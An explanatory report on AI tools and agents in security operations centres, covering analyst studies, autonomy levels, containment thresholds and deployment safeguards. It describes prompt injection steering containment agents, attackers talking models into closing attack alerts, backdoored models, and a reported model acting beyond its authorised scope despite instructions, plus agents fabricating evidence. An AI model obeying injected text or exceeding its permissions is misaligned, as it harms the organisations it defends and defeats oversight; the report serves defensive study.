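*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and had volunteered for the trial. About 31% of the queries were about commands found during investigations, and typically asked what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code. SecurityBrief UK reported that only 4% asked for a direct answer, such as "is this malicious?"

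Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. The study's set-up made this likely. GPT-4 could not have investigated an alert, because it had no access to the company's systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data.

The 4% also understates how often analysts received the model's judgement. When they asked what a command did, the answer often included its likely purpose and any suspicious behaviour. An analyst told that a command is part of a routine update has more or less been given a verdict. The researchers did not systematically analyse the answers, so their data cannot show how often they were right.

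Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely between analysts. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. Even in the busiest month, 20 of the volunteers did not use the model.

Reddit posts give a wider but less reliable picture. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use for language models, 139 concerned triage or incident response. When people wrote about tools they actually used, the tasks tended to be lower-risk, with results that were easier to check. Comments were mostly positive about what the tools could do and how much time they saved, but mostly negative about their reliability and autonomy.

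Only five Reddit posts described systems that handled whole classes of work with almost no human involvement. In one of them, a self-described chief information security officer wrote that the organisation's system isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts by itself. Nobody can verify who wrote these posts, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than their colleagues.

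Some writers praised results they had no way to check. One reported that an agent reduced half a million alerts and events a month to one to three relevant alerts a day. The analyst doesn't see the rest, more than 16,000 a day, including any attacks the agent wrongly discarded.

### Reports and summaries, but not verdicts

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Only seven were SOC analysts. The others were engineers, managers, CISOs and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. All had experience with language models. Each interviewee listed possible uses and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. The lists produced 15 uses.

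Incident reports and summaries of threat news scored well on both measures. One engineer's SOC was still testing automated reports at the time of the interview and later put them into regular use. Most interviewees rejected language models for core decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They objected that an alarm should not depend on chance, and that a model couldn't process millions of log records a day. Many also found that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

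Some organisations had already automated more than most interviewees thought wise. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within a short time.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one CISO said. The interviewers had put over-reliance on a list of five risks to rate, which may have made it more prominent. Earlier studies also asked different people different questions, which limits comparison. Still, it makes sense that analysts would worry less about time lost to false alarms and more about missed attacks once they let a model close alerts instead of checking every one themselves.

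A majority wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would bring back some of the work of checking false alarms. If a model flagged one more harmless alert in every 100, analysts would have about 100 extra alerts to investigate in a queue of 10,000. At Prophet Security's average of 75 minutes per investigation, that would take about 125 hours.

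### Adopting tools despite the doubts

In earlier studies, doubts about reliability accompanied low adoption. Many of Thurner's interviewees had similar doubts but were still very willing to adopt language models. They argued that attackers were using AI and that companies slow to adopt it would fall behind. One engineer, whose SOC was in the early stages of adoption, called the pressure "immense". In Lee and See's terms, these interviewees were willing to rely on tools they did not fully trust. The study cannot show how common this attitude is, because its participants were recruited from people who already had experience with language models and were willing to discuss them.

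The interviewees' safeguards lagged behind their own advice:

- Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents before it answers. Only one reported using it.
- Several proposed training a model further on security data, but none had done so.
- Almost all thought that running models on the organisation's own computers would solve the problem of data leaks, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud services.

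One CISO said that employees had even forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could put it into ChatGPT.

A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output. One manager described how people could stop checking altogether. They skip a review because the tool has worked well. Missed attacks can stay hidden for months, so skipping the review seems harmless, and they skip the next one too.

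### An agent inside a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an agent in daily use. Two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC and built an agent for its routine alerts. The agent looks up addresses, searches logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read records but not change anything. Other analysts could use it during the last four months of the 14-month project. The researchers studied 108 cases from six of these analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them.

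The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 98 cases (91%). They agreed with its verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). They seem to have been willing to use its evidence without accepting its conclusion. The table compares the verdicts, and some of its cells are calculated from the published totals.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
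|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 cases) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 cases) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 cases) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the alert less serious. They overturned none of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The figures therefore show that analysts corrected what they saw as excessive caution, but they provide almost no evidence about whether analysts would catch an attack the agent had missed.

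Local knowledge explains many of the changes. In 15 of the 26 cases that went from uncertain to benign, the alert concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections on their own devices. Such knowledge is useful, but it also led the analyst in the first payroll example to dismiss the intruder's login as another employee on holiday.

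The researchers considered only one of the seven outright disagreements a clear error by the agent. The agent had assumed that a malware sample mentioned in the alert as background was on the computer under investigation. In another case the agent invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts barely used the agent in its first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages and security tools it had consulted, and over the last four weeks of the recorded period analysts used it for 47.9% of all cases. Banstola and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to easier checking, because the text-only model could make up text but couldn't fabricate screenshots. Saved work may explain the increase just as well, since analysts always attached screenshots to their reports and previously had to repeat the agent's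 searches to get them.

Analysts could also write their own instructions for the agent. When they did, a typical final report shared 98% of its wording with the agent's draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. This increase does not necessarily mean that analysts trusted the agent more, because many of their instructions concerned layout, and a draft in the analyst's preferred format needs less editing whether or not its verdict is right.

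Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. They timed the cases that used the agent but had only the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. One analyst said the agent saved ten minutes per case, but had estimated before the trial that a routine case took eight minutes.

### Tools built with their users

Hahn and colleagues spent six months in the SOC of a multinational company, where two doctoral students developed language-model tools with the staff. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of related security teams. One tool wrote database queries, another helped find the cause of an incident, and a third searched for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system.

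The first version of the query tool was unpopular. It relied mostly on examples from a vendor's website and could not take in the details of an alert, so it filled some fields with generic or invented values. The researchers added a box for log records, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts then reported using the tool more often. They still treated its output as provisional and judged whether it was quick to inspect, whether it was consistent, and whether checking it took more time than it saved.

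Joint development can give analysts good grounds for trusting a tool, because they see it fail and learn what it needs. It also creates goodwill towards the developers, which has no bearing on the tool's accuracy. Early in the project, the researchers could obtain approvals just by mentioning a respected employee who supported them. The analysts later gave their opinions of the tools to the people who had built them, which may have made those opinions more favourable. Hahn and colleagues explain how sceptical analysts came to use the tools, but they cannot show whether that use was justified, because they did not measure the accuracy of the analysts' decisions or how often the analysts caught errors.

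### Why analysts seem more careful in the field

Practitioners mostly come across as cautious in the interviews and field studies, but in Bono's trial, seeing the tool's verdicts made analysts much more likely to miss attacks that the tool had wrongly marked harmless. Self-report may explain part of the difference. Thurner and colleagues warn that interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output. People can also report only the errors they noticed.

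Selection also matters, because the analysts at eSentire and the university chose whether to use the tool and for which cases. At the university, managers also gave access only to the more experienced staff. Analysts in both settings may have avoided cases they expected the agent to handle badly, which the participants in Bono's trial could not do.

The university's agent was also unofficial, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say this would naturally make them careful, and that trust might change if management approved the agent. Some of Thurner's interviewees thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI system, which suggests that analysts might be less careful with an approved agent.

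The biggest difference is that Bono knew which verdicts were wrong. If one of the university agent's 38 "benign" verdicts had concealed an attack, and its analysts missed such errors as often as the analysts in Bono's trial did, there was a 46% chance that nobody would notice and the records would show the case as agreement. The findings of the field study and the trial are therefore compatible. Analysts overruled some of the tool's alarms in both, but only the trial could measure how many wrongly cleared attacks they missed.

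### Do analysts lose their skills?

Some practitioners expect long use of AI to weaken analysts' skills. One of Thurner's interviewees compared this to the decline in map reading and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. Others pointed out that junior staff seem to benefit most from the tools, but it may take an expert to notice the tools' mistakes.

Some analysts in the field studies showed signs of depending on the tools. Towards the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", the researchers' name for the agent. At the multinational company, a new recruit regularly began investigations with the tool for finding an incident's cause. Neither example shows that the analyst had lost the ability to work without the tool. The recruit thought the tool could help to train other beginners, and the analysts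 at eSentire often asked for explanations that might have taught them something.

None of these studies tested whether analysts became worse at working unaided. Testing this would require giving analysts comparable alerts without the tool before and after a long period of use, and comparing them with colleagues who had not used it. Recruits who start their careers with AI would need a separate test, because they may never develop skills that older analysts learned from routine triage.

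*AI cybersecurity study*, an account by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the eSentire study team's plans to examine two years of queries and ask analysts about their experiences. This work could show whether analysts keep asking about the same kinds of command. If they stop, they may have learned the answers, but confirming that would require testing them without the model.

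## When may a tool act without waiting for a person?

Whether an analyst sees a wrong verdict before it does harm depends on how much the SOC lets the tool do by itself. In the payroll example, an agent that has judged the 03:10 login malicious could work at any of four levels:

- **Recommending.** The agent advises locking the clerk's account, and an analyst decides and does it.
- **Acting after approval.** The agent prepares the lock and carries it out once an analyst agrees.
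- **Acting under supervision.** The agent locks the account and informs an analyst, who can stop or reverse the action.
- **Acting alone.** The agent locks the account, and no analyst follows the case.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) has a similar five-level scale, which starts with fully manual work. The usual labels can be misleading, because the framework uses "human-in-the-loop" for agents that involve analysts only in exceptional cases, while others use it for direct approval. Asking a vendor what happens if nobody answers is more useful. An account stays open if the agent needs approval to lock it, but stays locked if the agent is only supervised.

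An analyst supervising a fast tool has little control over it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent system that decides in under 100 milliseconds and finishes its response in about six seconds, most of which goes to writing an explanation. No analyst could step in that quickly, so in practice they could only undo the system's actions. The system allows reversible containment only after a second agent has checked the evidence.

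A tool's autonomy can also vary by target. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) acts automatically against most compromised accounts, but a person reviews some managed accounts, where a false positive would do the most damage to a real business.

### Closing an alert is also an action

A tool that closes an alert is taking an action, because nobody will then investigate, though discussions of autonomy usually concern locking accounts and isolating computers. An analyst could easily reopen the alert but, as with any missed attack, has no reason to look at it again.

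Tools already act on a large scale without waiting for a person. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, a security vendor, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in the company's monitoring service. Tsegai and colleagues, who built the alert-triage system AIDA, tell its model in the instructions that a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert and that a person may never review it.

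Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks can be missed when a model closes alerts. He simulated a large company's computer systems and had two versions of Google's Gemini model judge the alerts. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected with no open alert. More than half of the simulated alerts concerned attacks. In a real queue far fewer would, so a much smaller share of the closed alerts would hide an attack, but the model could still miss just as large a share of the attacks.

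An intruder can also try to get an alert closed. In another of Canale's tests, a simulated attacker saw each verdict and could try again with a different cover story, such as a claim that engineers had authorised an urgent fix. Within eight attempts, the weaker Gemini model closed 56% of the attack alerts it had previously left open.

Canale then added a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and let the model close the others only if its self-reported confidence was at least 0.9. He also improved the earlier detection stages. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the stronger Gemini model kept none of the other 25 from them. In three new periods, it kept four attacks from analysts, so the rule reduced the problem but did not remove it.

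### How sure must the tool be?

The right level of certainty for containment depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C(miss) the cost of leaving a real attack alone, and C(false) the cost of containing something harmless. Containment has the lower expected cost when

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false).

Collecting the terms with *p* on the left gives *p* × (C(false) + C(miss)) > C(false), so the tool should contain when

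*p* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss)).

Suppose a missed intrusion costs 950 and wrongly isolating one employee's laptop costs 50 in lost work. The threshold for isolating the laptop is then 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 isolations are mistakes, which together cost 19 × 50 = 950, as much as the intrusion prevented by the one correct isolation. Wrongly isolating the central login server stops everyone from working and costs 2,000, so its threshold is 2,000 / (2,000 + 950), or 68%.

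The 950 for C(miss) has to be the damage that containment prevents minus the disruption it causes, because isolating the login server disrupts work even when the attack is real. If the total damage from the intrusion were only 950, spending 2,000 to stop it would never make sense. The threshold also rises when containment is less effective. For example, isolating one laptop prevents less damage if the intruder has already moved to other computers.

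### When the threshold fails

The rule works only with a probability, which an uncalibrated score doesn't provide. The detector whose alerts scored at 90% are attacks only 60% of the time would isolate the login server too readily if it applied the 68% threshold to its scores. For every 100 such alerts, it would cause 40 needless shutdowns, costing 80,000, to prevent 57,000 in losses from missed attacks. The same error does no harm for laptops, because 60% and 90% are both far above their 5% threshold.

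Language models can make this problem worse, because the confidence they state may be just a phrase they have learned. Canale trained a small model on examples that all stated a confidence of 0.9, and the model then gave 0.9 with every answer. A confidence threshold would have let the model act on all its verdicts if set at 0.9 and on none if set at 0.95.

C(false) is hard to estimate for irreversible actions. A wrongly isolated laptop costs 50 if somebody reconnects it within an hour. If the tool wipes the laptop instead, the owner may lose months of work and investigators may lose evidence. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system in which fixed detectors act on single, unambiguous events before a language model selects any further actions. Some detectors end a user's session, which the user can usually restart by logging in again, while another deletes a user account. These two actions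 need different thresholds even if the detectors are equally accurate.

Reversible actions also let a team act before it finishes investigating. Bugal's examples are stopping a suspicious process from spreading to other systems and preventing a user from opening more sessions. A tool might take such a step at 10% and leave the complete lockout to an analyst.

The rule fails more seriously when the attacker wants the shutdown. An intruder who knows that the tool isolates laptops at 5% can plant weak evidence on 200 of them and shut down a department. The past error rate doesn't apply to planted evidence, and losing 200 laptops at once may cost far more than 200 × 50. Being certain that an attack is real doesn't solve this problem, because an extortionist might openly attack the login server to make the company disconnect it.

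### Tests on misleading evidence

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how language-model agents decide on containment when some of the evidence contains malicious injected instructions. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen passwords, moves between computers and tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate computers, block internet domains, reset accounts and submit a report. The attack continues while the agent investigates.

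Four models at or near the frontier in January 2026 each handled 40 incidents. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the third can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrongful containment | Wrongful, among incidents with containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 82.5 | 83 | 4.1 |
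| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5 | 65 | 70 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75 | 57.5 | 77 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 45 | 72 | 10.6 |

According to Barnes, the models always identified the real threat when they acted, so the wrongful containments were in addition to correct ones. In most cases, the models had not first checked trusted evidence about the computer, domain or account they acted against. GPT-5.2 had done so before only 37.5% of its containment actions.

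Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longer and had the fewest incidents with wrongful actions. The third column weakens that conclusion, because when Sonnet did act, it harmed something innocent in 72% of incidents, about as often as DeepSeek. Its lower total comes mostly from the 15 incidents in which it contained nothing, although an attack was under way. Barnes's scoring doesn't penalize such omissions, but with a missed intrusion valued at 950 and a laptop at 50, they would be the worse mistake.

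The agents also look less accurate when results are counted by incident rather than by action. The models took roughly 0.43 wrongful actions for each correct one, so about 70% of their actions were right. By the earlier arithmetic, that accuracy is more than enough for isolating laptops but barely enough for isolating the login server. The study did not compare the models with people, and newer models may do better.

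Injected text that crudely told the agent to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked, but text tailored to the incident led to a violation in 15% to 25% of cases. Barnes counts a violation when the agent's action or search uses a detail, such as a computer's name, that appeared only in the injected text.

Canale's simulation compared automatic containment with human review on 73 attacks. Under one policy, a simulated reviewer examined every alert. Under the other, the tool isolated the target at once if its verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if its verdict was "benign", and sent the remaining alerts to the reviewer.

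| | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | none | 2 of 16 |

The automatic policy was much faster but contained about half as many attacks. Canale attributes the loss to attacks whose alerts the model closed. Wrongful isolations were a smaller problem, since 14 of the 16 daily actions were correct. A SOC could let a tool contain attacks but not close alerts, which would keep much of the speed and send the "benign" verdicts to analysts. Canale doesn't report testing this combination. He describes delays for his simulated reviewers but no errors of judgement, so real analysts would probably contain fewer than 32 attacks.

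### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). This is the best-known shutdown caused by security software, but it did not involve a decision to contain anything.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the company's sensor, a program on each protected computer, and the patterns it compares with the computer's activity. CrowdStrike sends out these patterns in frequent content updates. In February 2024, it added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no problems at first because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

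One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases missed the fault because they also accepted any value in that field. The program that checked new patterns before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Several earlier updates had worked after release, but none of them had used the 21st field.

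The faulty patterns were behavioural rules written by people, and CrowdStrike describes them as separate from the AI models in the same sensor. The outage is therefore evidence about the risk of giving a tool privileged access to a computer, not evidence that a model made a bad judgement. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every program and block malicious ones. A fault there can stop the whole computer, and because that part loads early in start-up, the computer could crash again on restarting. CrowdStrike also did not release the update in stages, so the mistake reached all its customers at nearly the same time.

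Requiring an analyst to approve every containment would not have prevented the outage, because the sensor was not containing an attack. The damage a security tool can do depends on what it has permission to change and how many computers it reaches, whether or not it contains any AI. An agent allowed to isolate every computer in a company could cause a similar outage without access to the kernel. Withholding permissions is also safer than telling an agent not to use them, because the agent may not follow the instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a frontier model took attack actions outside its authorised scope in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

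### Speed against approval

People who favour automatic containment argue that analysts are too slow. *PocketAgents* (2026) cites the data breach at the credit agency Equifax and the ransomware attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline as examples of the damage a delayed response can cause. Attacks may now need less human effort. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took control of a well-protected simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The faster one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

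The test was run with the models' safeguards off and no security team defending the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show a model could evade a capable security operations centre. If an intrusion takes 15 hours and an early step raises an alert, a half-hour wait for approval leaves plenty of time to respond. But an attack of that length that begins at 18:00 on a Friday would be over by Saturday morning, and many organisations have nobody watching during those hours. Whether a tool can wait for approval depends on the time between the first alert and the damage, which can be very short if the alert comes late.

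The threshold compared containing with doing nothing. Asking an analyst is a third option, which costs the analyst's time (*c*) and, if the attack is real, the extra damage done while the tool waits (*d*). If the analyst always decides correctly, acting at once is cheaper than asking when

(1 − *p*) × C(false) < *c* + *p* × *d*.

Suppose the analyst's time costs 40 and the delay costs 200. For the laptop, asking never has the lowest expected cost. At the 5% threshold, isolating it at once has an expected cost of 47.50, compared with 50 for asking, and the gap widens as *p* rises. For the login server, acting at once has the lowest expected cost only when *p* is above 89%. The tool should ask when *p* is between about 5% and 89%, and leave the server alone when *p* is lower. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for shutting down the server automatically from 68% to 89%. At night,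 when waiting could cost most of the 950, the threshold moves back towards 68%.

### When is approval a real check?

This calculation applies to an analyst who never makes a mistake. Suppose the tool is 70% sure that the login server is under attack and asks for approval to isolate it. Asking costs 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 180 on average. A perfect analyst would save an average of 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 by rejecting every mistaken request, but an analyst who approves everything would save nothing. Asking is worthwhile only if the analyst rejects more than 180 / 600 = 30% of the mistaken requests, or a higher share if the analyst also rejects some correct ones.

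It is uncertain whether analysts reach 30%. In Bono's phishing trial, those who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 46% of the planted false alarms, but they could read the whole email. Someone asked only to approve isolating "host 10.0.4.12" has much less information. *PocketAgents* requires a recommendation such as "block the suspicious host" to specify the action, target and scope before it can change anything. An approver needs the same details, along with the evidence and an explanation of what will stop working. For host 10.0.4.12, the approver should be told that it is the login server and that isolating it will leave 3,000 people unable to work.

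The approver also needs enough time and authority to refuse. An analyst who expects blame for every missed intrusion but none for an outage will approve nearly everything. A SOC could let the tool isolate laptops without approval, so that analysts have time to review the few actions that could stop the whole company's work.

If a log shows that analysts approved all 400 of last month's requests, they may have reviewed 400 correct requests carefully or approved them all without reading any. The SOC can check by adding some requests that an attentive analyst would refuse, disabling the actions those requests would trigger, and counting how many the analysts approve.

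## Which conditions make deployment reliable?

Limited permissions and careful approval reduce the harm a wrong verdict can do. A SOC also has to find out whether a tool works on the SOC's own alerts, and notice if it stops working. In 2019, Taddeo and colleagues proposed three requirements for this: in-house development, adversarial training, and constant monitoring against a clone of the system. They considered these preconditions for using AI reliably in any cybersecurity task, and wanted them to become essential for national critical infrastructure.

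### In-house development and adversarial training

The first requirement applies mainly to suppliers, who should design and train their own models, collect and check the data themselves, and store it securely. Taddeo and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI exploit outside services. For example, someone who breaks into the cloud service where a supplier trains a detector may reach both the model and its training data.

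A supplier can still meet this requirement for a detector that scores logins. Meeting it is much harder with copilots and agents, which often run on another company's language model. AIDA, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Few security vendors could afford to train a comparable model themselves.

Running an openly available model on the SOC's own computers meets part of the requirement, because it keeps the model and the SOC's data out of a third party's cloud. But other people chose the training data, and any backdoor in the model comes with the file. Training on in-house data isn't completely safe either, because outsiders write many log fields and can influence the verdicts a filter learns from.

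In-house development may also produce a weaker tool. Suppose an in-house detector catches 60% of attacks and certainly has no backdoor, while a purchased one catches 90% but has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that lets every attack through. The purchased detector catches about 89% of attacks on average (0.99 × 90%), so it is the better choice for a small business such as a bakery. For an electricity grid, the average is misleading because the attackers most able to plant a backdoor are the ones the grid most needs to stop. This supports the paper's view that full compliance matters most for national security and defence.

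Adversarial training mostly protects against the alterations a supplier anticipated, as McFadden and colleagues found when attackers used code fragments left out of the training. Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that the training's value depends on how sophisticated the simulated attacker is, and they want standards to set a minimum. A SOC that rents a language model can't retrain it but can ask the supplier which attacks were used in training and test the tool with others.

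### What can a clone detect?

For the third requirement, the supplier keeps a copy of the deployed system in a controlled environment and regularly attacks it in exercises to establish how the system should behave. Software then continuously compares the deployed system with this baseline and raises an alert if the two diverge enough.

Suppose a login detector and its clone receive the same logins, and both score a suspicious one at 0.87. An intruder then breaks into the server and alters the deployed detector so that it scores the same login at 0.05. The clone still gives 0.87, and the difference reveals tampering that no test before deployment could have revealed.

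The comparison can't reveal an error that both copies make. If the backdoor came from the training data, both copies give 0.05. Both also miss malware disguised to evade the detector. If the detector keeps learning, a clone that receives the same updates learns from the same poisoned records. Without those updates, the two gradually diverge for harmless reasons, such as new working hours.

If a model stays fixed, a program can check it with fewer resources by calculating a short code (a hash) from the model file and raising an alert if the code changes. This detects changes to the file, but not tampering with the software that prepares records for the model. A clone might reveal that tampering.

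Taddeo and colleagues warn that a threshold of 0% divergence may make monitoring unworkable. They think it could still suit systems that meet the first two requirements, in-house development and adversarial training, because small divergences should then be rare. That is reasonable for a detector that always gives the same input the same score. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical agents that meet both requirements may still run different searches and reach different verdicts.

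If two clean copies disagree on 2% of alerts, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day will see about 20 disagreements, and with a 0% threshold each would be a false alarm. The SOC could instead raise an alarm at 34 or more disagreements, which would happen by chance on less than one day in 300. However, an intruder who changed the verdicts on five alerts a day would probably go unnoticed.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't keep a clone of it because they don't have the model itself. Sending each alert twice would only mean querying the same supplier's model twice.

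Taddeo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a detector whose owner can't rule out a backdoor. Meeting all three requirements makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out, so a SOC also needs safeguards that work when the model is compromised.

### A deployment sequence

Suppose the payroll clerk's company has bought an agent that closes or escalates alerts, and could introduce it in seven steps. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2025) also recommends several of these steps, but it is a conceptual paper with no experiments or peer review. The main reason to follow the sequence is therefore that each step addresses specific failures.

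1. Run the agent beside the existing work, without any effect on it. Analysts handle every alert as before and don't see the agent's verdicts, since seeing them would influence their own. The company learns how the agent copes with its alerts before an error can do harm. This measures false alarms well but missed attacks badly. With 900 alerts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is a real attack, four weeks would include only two or three attacks.
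2. Test the agent on the company's own records in order of date. The company adjusts instructions and thresholds using older records and tests them on newer ones, which avoids the leakage that inflates many published scores. The test period should include a change in normal activity, such as a new remote-access service. Chowdhury and Tanvir also suggest adding faults to the replayed logs, because an agent may treat missing records as a sign that nothing happened.
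3. Plant known attacks, since real ones are too rare to show how many the agent misses. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded activity into a SIEM in its original order and hid the correct answers from the agents, and a company could do the same. It should include attacks that leave few records and attacks with forged notes in the logs, and should choose the pass mark before it sees the results.
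4. Limit the agent's permissions. It starts with read access and later receives reversible actions, each with its own threshold for acting alone. Chowdhury and Tanvir recommend a rate limit on automatic containment. If the agent can isolate only five laptops an hour, an intruder who plants evidence on 200 of them can't use it to shut down a department. The limit would also slow the response to a real outbreak, so reaching it should alert an analyst immediately.
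5. Keep the raw evidence visible. The agent's report links to the original records, lists every search, including those that found nothing, and names the model version. The agent has no permission to edit these records. Analysts can then check a persuasive summary, and investigators can later reconstruct an error.
6. Release the agent in stages, with a way back to the previous version. It first handles one type of alert or one office, so a fault that the tests missed affects few cases. The CrowdStrike update caused so much damage partly because it reached nearly everyone at once. Going back to the old version doesn't reopen any alerts, so the SOC also has to put those that the faulty version closed back in the queue.
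7. Keep an independent way of detecting attacks. Some fixed rules and behaviour checks send alerts straight to analysts, and the agent can't close them. This can still catch an attack when the agent has a backdoor that no test revealed. If the agent misses 10% of attacks, the rules miss 40%, and the misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if both read the same log, an intruder who disables it can get past both at once.

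Some protection can come from outside the SOC. A phone call to confirm any change in payment details could prevent the payroll theft even if every detection tool failed.

A new model version should go through the tests again before release. A small company without the staff for the whole sequence would probably gain most from testing with planted attacks, limiting permissions and keeping an independent detection path, none of which requires access to the model's internals.

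Chowdhury and Tanvir also suggest treating the tool's failures as operational incidents. The first sign might be analysts suddenly overriding more of its verdicts. The team then restricts the tool while it investigates whether the cause is missing data, drift or an attacker, tells analysts what happened, and tests the repair before restoring the tool's permissions. Telling analysts might keep a brief period of failures from causing lasting distrust.

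### When the model changes, fails or refuses

A SOC that uses a hosted model depends on the supplier's servers, release schedule and safety filters. The supplier may replace the model without the SOC noticing. To detect this, the SOC can run the same 50 known attacks through the agent every morning. If it normally catches 48 and one day catches 40, the model or something around it has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would produce a result that low less than once in 10,000 days. A contract can also fix the model version for a period and require notice before the supplier withdraws it.

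The service can also stop working. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, possibly during an attack. An intruder might cause an outage by triggering enough alerts to exhaust the customer's usage limit.

A company that cut its staff after buying the agent can't investigate a whole shift's alerts by hand if the agent fails, so it has to decide in advance which alerts people will handle first. Chowdhury and Tanvir recommend falling back on fixed rules or more cautious thresholds when log data stops arriving, and the same plan would help when a model stops responding. Any alert that no person or system has examined should stay open.

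A working model may also refuse the task, as happened during the Hugging Face breach, and some attackers insert forbidden text to provoke refusals. The planted attacks should therefore include real malicious code and such text, so that the SOC finds out before an emergency whether the model will refuse.

A second model can take over in these cases, but only if the SOC has tested it. AIDA's accuracy varied widely with the model it ran on. Tsegai and colleagues report that the best openly available model was Qwen3.5 9B, which matched GPT-4.1's score and is small enough for a company to run itself. The benchmark was easy, so this doesn't show that the two models are equally good in general. But an outside supplier can't switch off a local copy or change it without warning.

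### How many closed alerts should people check?

Planted attacks test only for the kinds of attack the SOC thought of. To learn what else the tool misses, someone has to reopen a random sample of the alerts it closed and investigate them properly.

If a share *p* of the closed alerts are really attacks, the chance that *n* random closures include none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

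(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no missed attacks in a random sample of *n* closures, the SOC can be 95% confident that the rate of missed attacks among closures is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a sample of 3,000, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If reviewers find one missed attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630.

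Even if only 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a missed attack, the total can be large. By Stellar Cyber's count, its triage tool closed about 88,000 alerts during customer trials. If reviewers had checked 3,000 of those closures and found nothing wrong, the 88,000 could still have included up to about 88 missed attacks.

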